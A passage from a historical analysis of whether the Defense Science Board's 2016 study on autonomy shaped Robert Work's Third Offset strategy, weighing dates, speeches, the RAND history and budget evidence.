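But this is mostly about noticing and stopping a failure, and the Federation was asking about failures that nobody stops. The panel referred several times to "high-regret" outcomes and named accidental attacks on friendly forces and harm to civilians among the dangers. But in its chapter on trust, it did not work through how one error might lead to others, how identical machines might fail together in large numbers, or how bad the result could be. The Federation's criticism therefore seems fair.

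The panel acknowledged weaknesses in its own remedies. It wrote that existing methods were inadequate for testing software that learns, so a system might change after passing its tests. It also noted the well-documented problem that a human backup who is busy with another task often cannot take over suddenly and work out what has gone wrong. An enemy could exploit even a safety feature, such as a machine's instruction to return to base, a function that the 2012 task force had wanted the armed services to use more.

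## Whether the strategy shaped the study or the study shaped the strategy

Work's strategy may have prompted the Board's study, or the study may have given the strategy its focus on AI and autonomy. Both may also have grown out of older military research and commercial progress, through many of the same people. These accounts are partly compatible. For example, Kendall could have commissioned the study because of the strategy, and the panel's conclusions could then have changed the strategy.

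### The case for each account

Judging by the dates, the strategy seems to have prompted the study. Kendall sent his memo two days after Hagel's announcement, and Work, who ran Hagel's initiative, had called for preparations for robotic warfare that January. Work also listed the study among several reviews in a speech at CNAS on December 14, 2015 (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*): "We asked the Defense Science Board to assess key technology trends."

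Work gave a fuller account a year later. In the transcript of Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), he explained that the Pentagon wanted to improve its "battle networks," which link sensors, command posts and weapons, and had asked the Board how best to do it.

But Kendall did not mention battle networks, China or Russia in his four questions. Work may have put his own question to the panel when he briefed it in March 2015, or he may have reworded the request in hindsight to fit the panel's answer. Inside Defense called the study a follow-up to Hagel's initiative. Apart from that report, the only evidence that the announcement led to the memo is their dates, which are so close, just two days apart, that officials had probably been preparing both at once.

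Work is the main source for the view that the study gave the strategy its focus. In November 2015, he named "two major efforts" behind his approach, the LRRDPP and the Board's study, according to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. Gentile and colleagues likewise write that the study "indelibly shaped" his thinking.

The case for common origins is an inference, though Work supplied some of the evidence. The 2012 task force had urged wider use of autonomy before he returned to the Pentagon, and several of its members sat on the new panel. In his CNAS speech, Work also listed the LRRDPP, research by DARPA, studies of threats to American satellites and power projection, and a review of gaps in the Pentagon's weapons programs. He found "remarkable consistency" among them and the Board's study. The recurring theme was people and machines working and fighting together.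 If the other reviews did share that theme, he might have reached the same conclusion without the Board.

Work and the panel also both thought that business was driving progress in AI, and both cited research on robots and AI by Bank of America Merrill Lynch. Work cited its forecast that smart machines would do 45 percent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 percent. The Defense Science Board used it to report that American and Japanese companies had invested more than $2 billion in autonomous systems in 2014.

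### What Work believed before the study

Work was interested in unmanned weapons long before the study. Between 1995 and 2000, his first think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, worked with the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on a series of wargames called "Future Warfare 20XX." The games featured an enemy modeled on a rising China and made heavy use of unmanned vehicles with at least some autonomy. Work studied this history after he joined the think tank, according to Gentile and colleagues. At his Senate confirmation hearing for the Navy post, he said that the United States was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies."

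The report Work and Brimley published in January 2014, *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, took its title from those games. They argued that the United States was losing its near-monopoly on guided weapons and should prepare for wars dominated by plentiful sensors, electric weapons and "ubiquitous unmanned and autonomous systems in all operating domains." They expected civilian companies to drive much of the technology and feared that other countries would adopt it faster than the Pentagon's large bureaucracy could. Gentile and colleagues regard the report's closing section as, in many ways, a summary of the Third Offset.

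The study therefore cannot have given Work his belief in robots or in the importance of commercial technology, but it could have changed his view of where the advantage lay. The closing lines of *20YY* that Gentile and colleagues quote are about machines that move, sense and shoot, and do not mention AI. The panel gave much more attention to AI and to software that is not part of a vehicle.

It is hard to tell how much Work already thought this way in 2014. Gentile and colleagues include AI among the technologies he wanted the country to invest in when he returned to the Pentagon, but for this they cite a December 2015 speech and interviews from 2016 and 2019, all of which came after the panel had finished its summer session. In the lines they quote from his speech of September 30, 2014, he talked about geopolitical and budget problems rather than technology.

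### What he said after August 2015

On September 10, 2015, less than two weeks after the panel's session in Irvine ended, Work told an audience at the Royal United Services Institute in London that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming," as Defense News reported. He explained the idea with freestyle chess, in which people play with the help of computers. He said a person and a machine together beat either one alone about 70 percent of the time. He wanted "human-centered autonomy," with machines helping people make good decisions.

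By then Work had the main idea of his later speeches. He may have got it from the panel's August discussions, but the LRRDPP had also been due to report that summer. The Defense News article describes the LRRDPP as a survey of the "technology landscape" and does not mention the Board. That omission is only slight evidence that the LRRDPP mattered more, because a news article leaves out much.

Work's remarks that November are the best evidence that the panel influenced him. He credited the LRRDPP with working out how to fight a great power that has as many guided weapons as the United States and is fighting close to its own territory. He said the panel's members all believed that AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point," although they could not prove it. According to the Department of Defense transcript, he then asked how the United States might use this in an offset and answered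 that the first step was to "go after learning machines."

The published report supports Work's account, since it describes a "tipping point" that was hard to quantify. He had therefore heard one of the panel's main conclusions, and its caveat, about nine months before the report became public.

Work gave the Board more credit over time. In November 2015 its study was one of two efforts he named, and in December it was one of five. By December 2016, in the Brookings transcript, he said the Board alone had told the Pentagon that AI and autonomy were the "key competition" it had to dominate. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he similarly credited the Board with the idea of putting AI and autonomous systems into America's battle networks to offset those of its rivals.

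In CNAS's *Transcript from Military AI Applications* (2020), Work said the Board had seen autonomy as the source of military advantage and AI as the way to get it, and he called this the "underlying premise" of the Third Offset. That cannot be true of the strategy as Hagel launched it, because the panel had not yet met, but it may fairly describe what the strategy became. Work also explained autonomy in 2020 as delegating to an entity the ability to create courses of action and choose among them, which is very close to the panel's definition.

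Work's later statements are less useful than those from 2015, because AI had since become more prominent and he may have remembered the study as more decisive than it was. Other writers add little independent support. Sadler (2016), a Navy captain, named the same two studies as the source of Work's ideas in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, but he drew on Work's CNAS speech. Gentile and colleagues rely on an interview with Work.

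Nearly everything said about the study's influence therefore comes from one man. He was well placed to know what had changed his mind. But he was also trying to win over a skeptical department, and having a panel of outside experts agree with him would have helped.

### The five building blocks

Work divided his approach into five "building blocks." In his November remarks he said that the LRRDPP and the Board's study had together "illuminated" them, but he didn't say which study had contributed which block. Comparing the examples he gave in 2015 with the ten projects and five "stretch problems" in the panel's report gives some idea of what each study contributed.

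| Building block | Work's examples | Closest match among the panel's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Defense against missiles and cyberattacks; early warning from large amounts of data | Automated response to cyberattacks; early warning of social movements |
| Human-machine collaboration | Chess teams; the F-35 pilot's helmet display | Software to plan air operations and logistics |
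| Assisted human operations | Wearable electronics; possibly exoskeletons | None |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Crewed aircraft paired with drones; undersea vehicles that release smaller ones | Drones to support ground troops; undersea vehicles that release smaller ones |
| Network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons | Bombs that work without GPS; missiles that share what they learn | A minefield of armed undersea vehicles |

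The evidence that the panel shaped the strategy is strongest for learning machines, because Work presented them as his response to its judgment about AI. Some of the technology already existed, though. Work pointed to Israel's Iron Dome, which automatically identifies incoming rockets that will land harmlessly and leaves them alone. He also cited two DARPA programs meant to let aircraft respond to an unfamiliar enemy signal during a mission, instead of waiting for engineers to study it afterward.

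Work used "human-machine collaboration" to mean using computers to help people make better decisions faster. This fits the panel's interest in planning software and advisory systems. It also fits Kendall's original request, which included decision aids, so the idea was in circulation before the panel met.

The undersea vehicles are the most specific match. In December 2015 Work said the Pentagon was looking at large undersea vehicles that would release smaller ones, which would release smaller ones still and form networks. The panel's version was its offensive mining project. Because Work said the Pentagon was already examining the idea, the panel may have taken it from the Navy.

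Assisted human operations have no clear counterpart in the panel's projects, and the semi-autonomous weapons have only a partial one. Work's concern with jamming and the loss of GPS is at least as likely to have come from the LRRDPP, which studied war against an enemy with equally good guided weapons. The panel probably contributed more to the place of AI in the scheme than to the list itself.

### The problem in RAND's chronology

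Gentile and colleagues say the Board's 2016 study influenced Work at a time when it could not yet have done so. They write that he studied the Chinese and Russian threats intensely from June to November 2014 and needed to find technologies that would restore an American advantage. The study, they write, shaped his thinking "in this regard." They also describe meetings he held once he had "the basic idea for a Third Offset in place," and say that the basic concepts were ready by the fall of 2014.

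But Kendall did not commission the study until the middle of that November, and the panel heard its first briefers the following February.

They are unlikely to have confused the 2016 Summer Study with the 2012 task force's report, which Work could have read in 2014. They refer to the Summer Study by name and correctly summarize its advice to work more with researchers outside the Pentagon's usual circle.

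They more likely compressed the sequence. The passage comes from a section on the ideas behind the Third Offset, which they arrange partly by theme, and they give no separate date for the study's influence. They also relied on a June 2019 interview with Work, who by then may have remembered 2014 and 2015 as a single period of thinking. They may have meant that the study influenced him later, but someone reading the passage in order would get the wrong impression.

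Their claim agrees with what Work said at the time if the date is moved to the second half of 2015. It would also help explain a contradiction they noticed among the strategy's supporters, who sometimes named AI and autonomous vehicles as the answer and sometimes said no particular technology mattered. The contradiction may be partly due to the strategy becoming more specific after 2014, but not entirely, because Work still said at Brookings in December 2016 that "we don't know the destination" of the Third Offset.

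The RAND history is therefore reasonable evidence that the study affected the content of the strategy, but not that it affected the launch. Work and his aides devised their five lines of effort in June 2014, five months before the study existed. In his November 2015 remarks, Work traced Third Offset thinking back even further, to the Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ashton Carter had set up to find new uses for existing weapons against China's growing strength.

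### A shared phrase and a missing word

A passage on page 17 of the 2016 report is headed "Human-machine collaboration and combat teaming," which, apart from a hyphen, is the wording Work used in London in September 2015. The match is distinctive enough to suggest borrowing, but it cannot show who borrowed from whom.

Work was the first to use the phrase in public, but the panel had already held its main session by then, and he could have heard the phrase from a member. The panel was still editing its text in 2016 and could have added the heading after his speech. Both could also have taken the words from somebody else. "Human-machine collaboration" was already a common term among researchers, so only "combat teaming" is unusual.

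The passage weakly suggests that its heading came from Work. For him, collaboration helped people decide, while combat teaming put them into action alongside unmanned systems. The Defense Science Board made no such distinction. Its text under the heading discusses how people and machines should share tasks, goals and training, and never repeats "combat teaming." This is consistent with someone adding a familiar Pentagon phrase above text written without it, but an editor could have produced the same result in other ways.

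The word "offset" does not appear in the executive summary, the introduction, or the chapters on trust and on speeding up adoption. In these parts, the panel explained why autonomy mattered and how the whole department should change. Kaminski was a member and Work had briefed the panel, so it had plenty of chances to hear the word, but it evidently saw no need to present its advice as part of Work's strategy.

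That is weak evidence against the idea that Kendall commissioned the study to serve the Third Offset. But the panel reported to Kendall, and his questions were about autonomy. It may also have preferred not to tie its advice to a slogan that might not outlast the administration. The panel's reasoning was also close to Work's, since it too wanted the United States "to remain ahead of adversaries."

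### What the strategy used before publication

By the end of 2015 Work was using the panel's conclusions to argue for action. In his December speech he quoted the study, which had not yet been published, as saying that the United States was already in this competition "whether we like it or not" and had better prepare to dominate it.

The strategy was also affecting budgets before the study was published. At the Department of Defense event in November, Work said that the thinking behind the strategy had already guided "a lot of investments" for fiscal year 2016 and would guide more for 2017. The Pentagon prepared the 2016 request before the panel finished its work, so the study cannot have been the original reason for that spending. It could have influenced the 2017 budget, which Work was still completing that November.

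According to Sadler, the 2017 budget proposal included $18 billion for the Third Offset over five years, of which $3 billion was for teams of people and machines. The Pentagon wanted $3.6 billion of the total in the first year, less than 1 percent of its budget. These figures show that the Pentagon was seeking money for Work's main theme, but they don't show how much of the money resulted from the Board's advice rather than from the LRRDPP or programs already under way.

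There is clearer evidence that the study influenced the Pentagon afterward. The panel had recommended a dedicated effort to counter enemies' use of autonomy. Work told the Brookings audience that after the Board urged the Pentagon to compete in AI and autonomy, the Pentagon asked it for another summer study on how to counter them.
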